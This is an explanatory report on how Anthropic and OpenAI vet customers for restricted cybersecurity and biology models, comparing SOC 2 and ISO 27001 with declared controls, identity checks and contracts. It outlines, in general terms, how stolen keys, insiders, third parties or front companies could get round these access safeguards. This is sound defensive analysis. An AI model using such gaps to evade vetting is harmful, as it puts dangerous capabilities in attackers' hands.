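# SOC 2 and ISO 27001 as conditions of access to powerful AI models

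## What are SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and why would an AI company ask its customers for them?

SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 are two ways for an organisation to show outsiders how it protects information. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on the organisation's security controls under the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Controls are specific measures that lower a security risk, such as sign-in rules or background checks. With an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a certification body confirms that the organisation runs a system for managing information security that meets the international standard of that number. Here, "security credential" means either document or a similar outside assessment.

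For years buyers asked sellers for these documents. A company might send its payroll to an outside processor or its files to a cloud provider. KPMG's *SOC2* (2025) explains that managers still answer to boards, regulators and customers for outsourced tasks, and so need information about the provider's controls. SOC reports date from 2011, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, and many companies now seek a SOC 2 report because a contract with a business partner requires one. AI companies are among these sellers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists SOC 2 Type I and Type II reports and an ISO 27001 certificate among the credentials it offers to commercial customers.

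Some sellers now ask their buyers for proof of security. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires a company that wants to use a Claude model to test its own systems by attacking them to prove that it takes security seriously. A current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or SOC 2 Type II report is one of several proofs that Anthropic accepts. Buyers who ask sellers for these documents are worried about their data, whereas an AI company is worried about what its model could do in the hands of the buyer or of someone who gains access through the buyer. Most of that harm would fall on people outside the contract.

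### How an accounting firm arrives at a SOC 2 report

KPMG notes that, before an auditor arrives, managers of the organisation under audit decide which services and which system the report will cover, which categories of criteria apply, whether the report will be Type I or Type II, what period it will span, and how to treat suppliers. Managers also choose the controls. They then write a description of the system and sign an assertion that the description is accurate and the controls are suitable. The accounting firm examines both and gives its opinion in a report. The finished document contains the description, the assertion and the auditor's report.

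The auditor applies the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). A SOC 2 report may cover any of the five categories in the title. Availability concerns whether customers can reach the system, and processing integrity concerns whether it processes data completely and accurately. Confidentiality covers all sensitive information, while privacy covers only personal information. Management chooses the categories, but one set of criteria, which the AICPA calls the common criteria, applies to every report. The security category uses only this set, and each of the other four adds its own criteria. Every SOC 2 report therefore includes the security criteria, and the rest are optional.

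The criteria describe results and leave organisations fairly free to choose how to achieve them. One group covers how an organisation grants, restricts and removes access to its systems and prevents unauthorised entry. One company might satisfy a criterion on access with hardware keys and another with passwords plus a code sent by text message, if the auditor judges each suitable for the risks. The AICPA supplies "points of focus" to help interpret the criteria, but an auditor need not check that an organisation has addressed each of them. Many criteria also refer to the organisation's "objectives", which in a SOC 2 audit are its commitments to its customers and the requirements its system must meet. A company is therefore audited on promises to its own customers. An AI company is one of its suppliers, and the criteria do not by themselves require it to promise anyone anything about a supplier's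 model.

METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, holds sensitive information about unreleased models. Its *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025) is an example of a SOC 2 report and covers the platform on which METR runs its tests. METR chose to be audited only on the security category. The audit's scope includes the platform's data stores and supporting software but excludes developers' sandboxes and non-production accounts. Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts the platform, but the auditor, Insight Assurance, did not examine AWS's controls. The auditor's opinion holds only if AWS applied the controls that METR's design assumes. Use of the report is restricted to METR's management, current and prospective users and partners of the platform, and regulators, all of whom should know enough about the system to interpret it.

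METR's report is Type I. Insight Assurance judged whether the controls were suitably designed as of 1 August 2025, and its opinion holds only if they "operated effectively". A Type II report removes that condition because the auditor tests the controls over a period of months and lists each test and its result. To check that departing staff lose their accounts within a day, for example, an auditor might take a sample of leavers and compare the dates they left with the dates their accounts were closed. An auditor examined the booking system of the travel company ATPI (2025) over three months, from December 2024 to February 2025. *Spring 2026 SOC 1 and 2 reports are now available in OSCAL* (2026), from the cloud provider AWS, announces reports that cover 188 services over twelve months. KPMG advises organisations to consider a Type I report for their first attempt.

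If three of the former employees in the auditor's sample kept their accounts for a month after leaving, the auditor records an exception, and management can usually add a response. An exception does not by itself rule out a clean opinion. The auditor weighs whether the exceptions together mean that the organisation missed one of the criteria, and then chooses an opinion. SuperfastCPA's *ISC CPA Exam*, a study guide for accountants, lists four kinds. An unqualified opinion is a clean one. A qualified opinion is clean except for a problem that the auditor names, and an adverse opinion means that the problems are too serious or too widespread for a qualified one. An auditor who could not gather enough evidence issues a disclaimer, which states that the auditor gives no opinion. A company with a qualified opinion can still truthfully say that it has a SOC 2 report, so the reader has to open the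 report to learn which opinion it contains.

Accountants dislike the common phrase "SOC 2 certified". In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, says that SOC 2 is "not a certification". She argues that no two engagements have the same scope, and that a badge would imply they did. She also says the level of assurance is comparable to that of a financial audit, and notes that US state law reserves the work for licensed accountants. Other accountants inspect the firm's work through the AICPA's peer review, which the institute began to tighten for SOC 2 in mid-2026, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). The criteria are also due for revision. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* previews a version specific to SOC 2 and its public-facing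 counterpart, SOC 3, with new material on AI.

### How an organisation obtains an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate

ISO/IEC 27001 auditors look first at how an organisation manages security and only then at particular controls. They assess its information security management system. This system, which need not be software, consists of the policies, responsibilities and routines the organisation uses to find its risks, deal with them and check its own work.

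The organisation first decides which parts of itself the system will govern. It then assesses the risks to the information in those parts: what could go wrong, how likely each event is and how much damage it would do. It treats each risk by adding a control, changing its plans or accepting the risk. It then compares its chosen controls with a reference list at the back of the standard, Annex A. The online guide *ISO/IEC 27001 Certification* counts 93 controls there in the 2022 edition: 37 organisational, 8 concerning people, 14 physical and 34 technological. The organisation can leave some of these out, but it must record whether each one applies, and why, in a document called the statement of applicability. For example, a firm that writes no software can leave out the controls on secure coding if it gives that reason.

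A certification body then audits the organisation in two stages. At Stage 1 the auditors read the documents and check that the boundary, the risk assessment method and the statement of applicability are in order. At Stage 2 they review records, interview staff and observe work on site to check that the organisation does what it has written down. *Description of the Certification Procedure*, from the German certifier TÜV NORD CERT, follows the same order, with the certificate issued after Stage 2. *Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving confidence in certification*, from CQI, a professional body for quality managers, stresses that auditors should consider how an organisation's decisions about risk lead to its treatment plan and its statement of applicability.

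An ISO 27001 certificate lasts three years. According to the accreditation body IAS (2021), the certified company has surveillance audits in the first and second years after the decision to certify, and a recertification audit in the third, before the certificate expires. *Lifecycle of the ISO 27001 Certification Process*, a guide for clients by the auditing firm Schellman, explains that in each surveillance audit the auditor rechecks the management system but tests only a sample of the Annex A controls. A two-year-old certificate is therefore based on one full audit and one or two partial ones.

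Anyone could print a certificate, so its value depends on who approved the certifier. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes the standard jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission, but it certifies nobody and does not let anyone use its logo in connection with certification. It does not approve certifiers either, according to ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification*. National accreditation bodies do that by assessing certifiers against a general standard for audits of management systems, ISO/IEC 17021-1, and a supplement for information security, ISO/IEC 27006-1, which covers matters such as auditors' competence, their impartiality and the minimum length of an audit. In the United States, for example, the certification body behind NSF's *ISO/IEC 27001 Information Security Management System* is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation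 Board (ANAB).

An international organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), sits above the national bodies. *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI* (2026), from the British accreditor UKAS, reports that Global ACI took over from the two earlier international associations of accreditors on 1 January 2026. ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation* says it manages the arrangements by which accreditors recognise one another's work, so that a certificate issued under a German accreditation can be credible to a buyer in Texas. Accreditation is voluntary, and in ISO's view a certifier without it may still be reputable, but a buyer then has no independent confirmation of the certifier's competence. Buyers can look certificates up in CertSearch, an international database that contains only accredited ones.

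### Restricted models and access programmes

Most AI models are open to anyone with an account. A restricted model is available only to customers its developer has approved, usually because the model's most useful skills are also dangerous. For example, a model that can find flaws in software can help people repair those flaws or use them to break in.

Anthropic restricted access in this way when it introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It had found that the model could identify thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. Through *Project Glasswing*, the company gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

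A developer with about fifty customers, many of them well known, can decide case by case who gets access. Once any security team in the world may apply, it needs a procedure. An access programme is an AI company's procedure for giving vetted customers a restricted model, or a model with fewer refusals. Companies offer models with fewer refusals because the safeguards that block risky requests in widely available models also get in the way of legitimate work. For example, a tester who wants to confirm that a flaw is exploitable sends much the same request as an attacker would. The developer cannot tell from the request alone which of them sent it, so it looks at who is asking.

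Security credentials are attractive partly because they save time. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its middle tier, for offensive testing, within two weeks, though demand has slowed reviews. KPMG describes twelve weeks as fast for a SOC 2 engagement. No AI company could examine each applicant's security from scratch on Anthropic's schedule. A SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate lets it rely on an examination that the applicant has already paid someone else to do, often to satisfy the applicant's own customers.

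### Four ways a customer can become the weak point

An approved customer normally uses the model on servers that the AI company or a cloud provider runs, rather than receiving a copy. The customer sends requests through a login or an API key, a string of characters that identifies a program to the service. Controlling access therefore means controlling the accounts and keys, and the people who use them. These controls can fail in four ways.

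**A stolen account or key.** An attacker tricks an approved employee into typing a password on a fake website, or finds a key that a programmer left in public code. The attacker's requests then arrive under the customer's name, so the AI company at first has little reason to doubt them. Anthropic requires approved customers to replace keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a thief can use one. Of the four dangers, this is the closest to what SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 auditors usually examine, because access to systems is central to both.

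**Insider misuse.** An employee with a valid login could use the model against a former employer or sell its output. Background checks and records of each person's requests make this harder, and the AICPA's definition of security includes protection against misuse of software. But organisations usually design their insider controls around client data, which an engineer who uses a powerful model against an outside target may never touch.

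**Access can pass to a third party** without ill intent. If a consultancy uses its approved account on a client's behalf, or a software company builds the model into a product, people whom the AI company never vetted can end up steering the model. Anthropic requires separate approval for work done for a customer's own clients. The AICPA's criteria cover risks from vendors and business partners, but an auditor who applies them will mostly ask whether those outsiders could harm the audited company's service, while an AI company has to ask what they could do with the model.

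**A front company.** A front company is an attacker from the start, whereas in the other three cases a genuine customer loses control of its access. A criminal group or foreign intelligence service registers a business, gives it a website and a plausible line of security work, and applies. Its internal controls might be excellent, because it has its own secrets to protect. A security audit would therefore add expense and delay to the scheme but reveal little about what the company wanted the model for. The useful questions are who owns the business, how long it has existed and whether anyone can vouch for its work, which is why Anthropic asks organisations for a legal name, an address and a registration number whatever tier they apply for.

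## When does Anthropic ask for a certificate, and what else does it accept?

In Anthropic's published application rules, SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 appear only in the requirements for a company that wants Claude for its own red team, a group authorised to attack the company's systems to find weaknesses. They do not appear in the rules for testing firms, government teams, defenders or individual researchers.

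### From invitation to application

Anthropic chose the first members of Project Glasswing in April 2026 for the importance of their software, and its announcement does not mention a security credential. In June, Anthropic extended membership to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet "our security requirements" before it got access, but the June announcement does not list them.

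Anthropic used similar wording in August. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a further expansion, in collaboration with the US government, to organizations that protect critical infrastructure and "meet strict security control requirements". That phrase fits a list of specific measures at least as well as it fits a certificate. Anthropic's announcements therefore give no good reason to think that Glasswing members needed a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate.

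Security professionals outside Glasswing could seek access through the original Cyber Verification Program (CVP), which was free and had a single level of access. It relaxed the safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models but did not include Mythos. In June Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced tools, far more than it could invite one by one. On 6 October Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced the present version, which has three tiers and takes applications. It combines the two earlier programmes, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report.

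### What each tier allows and requires

All three tiers give access to the same models, including the Mythos family. They differ in how far Anthropic relaxes its safeguards on cybersecurity requests.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorised attacks on systems, development of exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
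| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Declared controls | Multi-factor sign-in; API keys replaced every seven days | Phishing-resistant sign-in; API keys replaced every seven days; company-domain accounts; organisation-controlled devices; outbound network controls; background checks | The Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
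| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Every tier still forbids some activities, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. The programme also leaves Anthropic's biology safeguards in place. Life scientists who want those relaxed apply to a separate programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Applicants state for themselves that they have certain controls. Anthropic calls this attestation, but auditors use that word for their own opinion, so this report calls it "self-declaration". Anthropic's software can enforce a few of the controls. In Claude Console, where organisations manage their use of the API, an administrator turns on the programme for a workspace, a separate area with its own members and settings. The workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements. If a company exceeds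 its limit on approved users, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. But no setting in the Console can show whether an employer ran background checks, so Anthropic initially relies on the applicant's statement that it did.

Anthropic also monitors approved customers for misuse. It requires them to let it retain data for this purpose, by default for 30 days for Mythos models. Some organisations are already exempt, and others may soon be able to keep the data themselves. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that a system for this entered public beta in November. The system looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

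Defense Access becomes stricter on 15 December 2026. Until then, Anthropic accepts any multi-factor sign-in, such as a password plus a code sent by text message. From that date, it requires a phishing-resistant method, such as a hardware key, that a fake website cannot capture. It will also stop allowing static or long-lived API keys in this tier, and recommends Workload Identity Federation instead. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* explains that a customer's program authenticates with an identity it already has, for example from its cloud provider, and receives a short-lived credential that works only for limited purposes. A thief who searches the customer's old code will therefore find no permanent Anthropic key.

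Anthropic's help page is inconsistent about API keys in the two higher tiers, Red Team and Specialized. Under its list of controls, applicants must replace keys at least every seven days, which implies that they may have some. But its Console setup instructions require both tiers to have API keys "turned off". An earlier October version supports the stricter reading. It gave Defense Access, the lowest tier, until 15 December "to stop using API keys", and a grace period for that tier alone makes most sense if the higher tiers were already barred from using them. Red Team and Specialized applicants who use the Console should therefore expect a ban on keys. The seven-day rule might still apply to customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider, or it might be an editing slip.

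An applicant for Specialized Access must show that it has authority to test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems or interbank transfer networks. It must also explain what it cannot do in the Red Team tier. Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government, although existing Glasswing members move into this tier without a new approval for current models. Earlier in 2026, the government ordered the suspension of all access to Mythos 5 under export controls, and Anthropic restored the model to a set of US organisations only after the government approved.

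The published requirements for Specialized Access do not mention SOC 2 or ISO 27001. Reviewers may still ask for evidence of either, but there are few enough applicants that they can examine each organisation directly.

Anthropic can also refuse an applicant with a flawless SOC 2 report for any of several reasons unrelated to the quality of its security. It considers whether the applicant's main business is defensive and whether anyone could compel the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

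### Where the certificate comes in

A company that applies for Red Team Access on behalf of its own staff must name the testing team and its leader and give its approximate size. It must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs evidence of the team's skill, which can be a professional certification in offensive security, published research or a redacted report of an internal test. Finally, it must prove that the organisation has a security programme. Anthropic accepts any one of these proofs:

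- a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or SOC 2 Type II report;
- the cybersecurity section of the company's latest annual report;
- a paid bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, that has run for at least 12 months;
- for operators of critical infrastructure, a security obligation that applies to their sector.

Infrastructure operators must also supply their listing in a sector registry.

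These proofs differ greatly in what they show. For a Type II report, an accounting firm tests a company's controls over a period of months. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must include a cybersecurity section in their annual reports and face legal penalties for misleading investors, but managers write the section themselves and nobody outside the company has to test the controls it describes. A bug bounty shows that a company wants to hear about flaws in its products and pays for the information, but it is little evidence of how staff handle their logins. A sector obligation shows that the operator has a duty, but not how well the operator meets it.

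Anthropic accepts the weakest of these forms of proof in place of the strongest, so it cannot be relying on the certificate to keep a customer's account safe. It more plausibly asks for proof to screen out organisations with no visible security programme. The account's security then depends on the declared controls, the settings that Anthropic's software enforces and the monitoring after approval.

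A SOC 2 report must be Type II, so a Type I report like METR's would not count, and an ISO 27001 certificate must be current. The rule sets no conditions on the content of either document, so a company need not show that the audit covered its red team or the computers on which the team will use Claude. The published rules also don't require an accredited certifier or a clean audit opinion. An Anthropic reviewer may check all of this, but only if the evidence makes that possible.

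Anthropic prefers links that it can check independently, such as an entry in a certification directory, and asks for the full, dated document where no public link exists. For some items it also accepts a company's own website, including a public page that lists its certificate. A reviewer can look for an ISO 27001 certificate in CertSearch if the certifier is accredited. SOC 2 has no comparable public register, and auditors restrict who may read the reports. Because Anthropic is a supplier to its applicants rather than a customer, some may need permission before they upload a report to its portal.

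### What Anthropic asks of testing firms and government teams

A company that tests other organisations' systems for a living needs a different kind of proof. Anthropic asks such a firm for one of the following, in the firm's own name:

- a listing as a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation that may assign identification numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws;
- full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association;
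- a recent credit in the CVE catalogue for finding a flaw;
- a testing accreditation, such as CREST or the British government's CHECK scheme.

A smaller firm with none of these can still apply if it meets all four of the following conditions. Its business registration must be at least a year old, and it must have public information about its testing services. It needs at least two testers with offensive security certifications. It must also supply a redacted contract document, a redacted test report, or a client reference from the last 12 months.

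A government red team states which team its members belong to, who leads it and roughly how large it is. It also confirms that each test is authorised in advance and supplies the same evidence of skill as a company's in-house team. Anthropic does not ask it to prove that its parent organisation has a security programme.

This evidence is better suited than a security audit to exposing a front company. A criminal group can write a security policy in a week, but would find it harder to produce a year-old registration, two certified testers and a client willing to vouch for it. The evidence reveals much less about whether a genuine firm protects its accounts. One credit for finding a flaw satisfies the list, and a skilled tester may still keep passwords in a text file. Anthropic has the firm's own declaration about its account security, as it does for every Red Team applicant. The difference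 in treatment is odd, because testing firms hold information about many clients' weaknesses and a thief might prefer their accounts to a retailer's.

Approval for a tier covers only work on the organisation's own systems, along with independent bug bounty research. To serve clients, a firm usually applies to offer a managed service, in which its staff operate Claude and review the finished work, which is all the client receives. Anthropic's reason is that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can access the model directly and try to steer it. Anthropic also takes applications for some defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers prompt it.

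Anthropic's early October instructions require a managed-service applicant to name a security contact and a company officer who signs off, and to confirm "six security commitments". They refer all applicants to a separate article, CVP Security Requirements, for details of each tier's controls. The instructions do not spell out the six commitments or reproduce the article, so they do not show whether either involves a certificate.

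### Five applicants

A bank listed on a US stock exchange might apply for Red Team Access for its 40-person red team, using a Claude Enterprise or Console account. The cybersecurity section it already publishes in its annual report is enough to prove its security programme. It does not need a SOC 2 Type II report or an ISO 27001 certificate, though either would be a useful alternative, especially if it is easier for a reviewer to check. If the bank uses the Console, its administrators count towards the limit of 75 people, so five administrators would bring its total to 45. To test an interbank transfer network, the bank would probably have to seek Specialized Access and choose at most 25 people.

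A certificate matters more to a privately owned software company with a small red team. Such a company may publish no annual report, run no bug bounty and have no sector obligation. A SOC 2 Type II report or an ISO 27001 certificate is then, in practice, the only proof it can offer. It could start a bug bounty, but the programme would not count for the first year.

**A two-person testing firm** doesn't need SOC 2 or ISO 27001 as evidence. A recent credit to the firm for finding a flaw is enough. A credit in one founder's name probably isn't, because Anthropic asks for evidence in the firm's name. Without a credit of its own, the firm must meet all four conditions for smaller firms, and both of its people must hold an offensive security certification. It must also declare the same background checks, network controls and other measures as the bank. It then needs approval for a managed service,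 since nearly all its work is for clients. Anthropic aims to decide on that second application in about a week.

**A hospital's defence team** that investigates intrusions and analyses malware does not need a certificate, because Defense Access covers that work. The hospital verifies its identity as an organisation, describes what the team does and declares that it has the two controls required until 15 December. It should prepare for the stricter rules that follow, because buying and handing out hardware keys for a whole team takes time. On a Team plan, access applies to every user, while an Enterprise plan lets the administrator limit it to the defence team. Running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify a hospital for Specialized Access. If the hospital hires outside testers, the testing firm should apply for Red Team Access.

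**An independent researcher** who hunts for bugs can apply only for Defense Access, and a certificate is again irrelevant. Anthropic checks the person instead. The researcher presents a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, which usually takes under five minutes, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. The researcher then describes the work and declares the tier's controls. The process could be quick under the older, single-level programme. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, van de Meer (2026) describes how Claude blocked a request mid-session in September, after which he applied the same day and obtained access following an identity check. A more thorough identity check will not help a researcher whose work includes writing exploits, because Anthropic admits only organisations to the tier that allows it.

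## What do OpenAI, other AI companies and governments ask for?

Many security teams that might apply to Anthropic's CVP could also apply to Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for security work. Daybreak's published rules don't mention SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001. OpenAI relies instead on identity checks, sign-in rules and a contract that makes the customer liable for misuse.

### What Daybreak Blue and Red unlock

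OpenAI introduced Daybreak's two tiers, Blue and Red, in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting frequent refusals from leading models at the time. Days earlier, OpenAI had delayed the release of Astra because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

A request can fail because a system outside the model blocks it or because OpenAI trained the model to decline it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Blue removes the outside system for general-purpose models, while Red gives access to models trained specifically for security work, which also decline less often. OpenAI tested the models on requests for advanced techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed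 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%.

Blue therefore gives an attacker little help with the most dangerous requests in that test. OpenAI intends it for defensive work such as code review, malware analysis and incident response, which the test did not cover. Red is for authorised attacks, exploit development and research into new flaws, so a mistaken approval there would do far more damage.

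OpenAI also now applies its standard safeguards to two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, even for Blue customers, and only Red approval reduces refusals on them. A defender with Blue approval gets fewer refusals only on older models.

Businesses, governments and individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue. Individuals cannot apply for Red, although OpenAI says a few may have it as an exception. Anthropic similarly admits individuals only to Defense Access.

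GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced on 5 November, sits above both tiers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those flaws were new. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, but that training does not prevent a thief from setting the scope. Approval for Red does not include access to GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI at first offered only to selected Red customers.

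### How OpenAI vets an organisation

A company starts with an intake form, which any user can begin but an administrator has to approve and submit. Persona, an identity verification firm, then emails the company's contact a "Know Your Business" check. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, once the company passes, OpenAI does its own eligibility and suitability checks and decides on Blue and Red separately. The published description gives only general factors for suitability, such as the intended use, the risks and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

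In the August 2026 version of its application, OpenAI also required a check of the submitter's government-issued ID and basic information about the business. These checks help against front companies because they establish that the business and the applicant exist. A real person with a registered business could still pass them and misuse the model, which is presumably why OpenAI adds a suitability review.

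After approval, the relaxed safeguards stay off until an administrator turns them on for particular users or for an API project that handles only internal work. A company must also enforce single sign-on in every organisation or workspace where it uses Red, so that staff log in through the employer's identity system. When someone leaves, the employer can then close one account to cut off their access to Claude, Daybreak and everything else connected to that system.

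Customers need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, and API use requires a network allowlist by default. The customer registers the internet addresses it will send requests from, and OpenAI rejects requests from any others. Someone who stole an API key would therefore also need access to the customer's network to use it. OpenAI also generally requires a feature called Private Safety Processing for API projects whose data it has agreed not to retain.

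OpenAI states that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access to the models. Customers who use them through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, also need OpenAI's approval.

The contract provides much of the remaining protection. Under the August terms, a customer warrants that everything on its intake form is true, and a false answer is a material breach. The customer must tell OpenAI if its answers change and immediately report any suspected misuse of its credentials. If someone uses those credentials in violation of the terms and a third party makes a claim, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs. The usual limits on a customer's liability do not apply. OpenAI exempts only government bodies that cannot legally accept the clause.

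Unlimited liability gives a bank a strong reason to protect its accounts, and it may get more attention from the bank's lawyers than a certificate would. It would do little to deter a criminal group whose front company has no assets.

### Individuals must own a hardware key

OpenAI has stricter sign-in requirements for individuals than for companies. Before starting the identity check, an individual applicant must have a paid plan, turn on a setting called Advanced Account Security, and have at least one physical security key that meets the FIDO2 standard for phishing-resistant sign-in. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager does not count, because software can copy or synchronise it.

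In May 2026, OpenAI announced that individuals using its most permissive security models would need Advanced Account Security from 1 June. In August, it announced that all individual Daybreak accounts would need hardware keys from 1 September. It later gave existing users until 1 October to comply or lose access.

During registration, the applicant's key sends signed information about its model, which OpenAI verifies. OpenAI advises buyers to look up the exact model in a public directory of certified products, and currently rejects two models, the TrustKey T110 and T120. If a user later turns off Advanced Account Security or removes the only qualifying key, OpenAI can withdraw its approval. The user then has to fix the account, verify their identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

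In May, an organisation could declare that its single sign-on used a phishing-resistant method, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). A lone researcher had to prove that they used such a method, while even a company with thousands of staff only had to say so. The difference exists for a practical reason. With single sign-on, staff log in to their employer's system, and OpenAI receives only confirmation that they have done so. It cannot easily see whether an employee used a hardware key or a code sent by text message. An audit that tested the employer's sign-in system could give OpenAI useful evidence about how staff log in.

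OpenAI found a technical fault in its identity verification process. It removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again.

### Could a certificate requirement be hidden in the forms?

OpenAI's public Daybreak rules, August contract terms and onboarding guide do not mention SOC 2 or ISO 27001. This is good evidence that there is no general certificate requirement, because a company that needed a SOC 2 report would want to know before it applied. But the application forms show later questions only after the applicant answers earlier ones. The first question on OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* form is whether the applicant is a government body or works on behalf of one, so different applicants may see different questions.

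OpenAI may also request "verification or trust information" during a review, and the August terms allow it to demand further documents from a customer it has already approved. A reviewer could ask for a SOC 2 report under either provision. If an applicant already has one, it would help to have it ready, but the published rules give no reason to buy one for Daybreak.

Security firms that want to use Daybreak to serve clients go through a separate process. Ordinary Daybreak approval covers internal work only and forbids resale or use in products for customers. OpenAI's partner programme lets selected firms build approved capabilities into their products or use them in a managed service. A firm first registers its interest. If its plans fit, OpenAI starts discussions, helps it build and test the service with safeguards, and then allows it to launch. In *Become a Daybreak partner*, OpenAI asks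 about the customer need, the proposed use and the capabilities the firm hopes to offer.

Neither partner page mentions SOC 2 or ISO 27001, but this is weaker evidence that no requirement exists than it is for ordinary Daybreak access, because partners negotiate with OpenAI directly. A requirement could easily appear in those negotiations or the resulting contract. Such a requirement would make sense, because a partner that builds the model into a product becomes OpenAI's supplier of a finished service as well as its customer.

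OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures*, last updated in June 2025, requires each supplier to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to review its controls against a recognised standard, such as SOC 2 Type II or ISO 27001. The supplier must provide the full report or a summary on request, and OpenAI may inspect the supplier's records and facilities itself. Suppliers of online services also need an annual penetration test, in which outside testers try to break in.

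A payroll firm that works for OpenAI therefore needs an independent audit, while a company that uses GPT-6 Cyber to write exploits apparently does not. The difference makes some sense, because OpenAI's supplier rules mainly protect data that OpenAI has handed over and can no longer watch, whereas a Daybreak customer uses a model on servers where OpenAI, or a cloud provider such as Amazon, can still control access and block requests. Several of the supplier rules would still suit Daybreak customers well. For example, suppliers must review staff access at least quarterly and disable a departing employee's credentials within one business day. Either rule would make an old Daybreak login harder to abuse.

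### Biology: governance on the applicant's word

OpenAI runs two access programmes for life scientists. Trusted Access for Biology Research lets vetted organisations use the company's general-purpose models for legitimate biological work. The other programme gives access to GPT-Rosalind, a family of models built for life sciences that includes the company's most capable models for biology.

The first programme asks for a verifiable identity, proof of affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. A company that makes accounting software would therefore have trouble explaining why it wanted help with vaccine design. In OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the applicant also warrants that its organisation has:

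- misconduct policies and channels for reporting misconduct, such as anonymous reports;
- basic controls on insider risk, such as regular reviews of who has access, separation of duties for privileged roles, and background checks where appropriate;
- a named person who is responsible for monitoring insider threats and overseeing use of the programme.

The organisation must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected or actual unauthorised access, misuse or compromise. OpenAI gives its own suppliers 48 hours to report a security incident.

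These conditions are aimed at trusted people who misuse their access. A scientist who wanted to make a pathogen more dangerous might already have a login, a laboratory and a plausible project. Colleagues would be better placed than an outside auditor to notice that the work had changed, but they need somewhere to report it and someone whose job is to act. However, OpenAI's form accepts a declaration, so a university could tick the box because it has a misconduct office, even if nobody in that office has heard of the AI programme. Requiring a named lead helps, because OpenAI can ask that person what they have done.

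OpenAI asks applicants for GPT-Rosalind similar questions about misconduct, insider risk and a responsible person. Under OpenAI's *Request access*, the organisation should also give staff only the access they have an approved need for, and remove it promptly when the need ends. It should protect its systems against account compromise and have "enterprise-grade security systems", a phrase OpenAI does not define. A SOC 2 report or a description of the sign-in system would be natural evidence of these, but OpenAI names neither in the form. The person who applies completes a government ID check and supplies basic business information.

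OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers, Discovery and Research. The Discovery tier is for everyday work, such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and has its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. The Research tier supports frontier biology and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. An organisation in Discovery needs a further review before it can move to Research.

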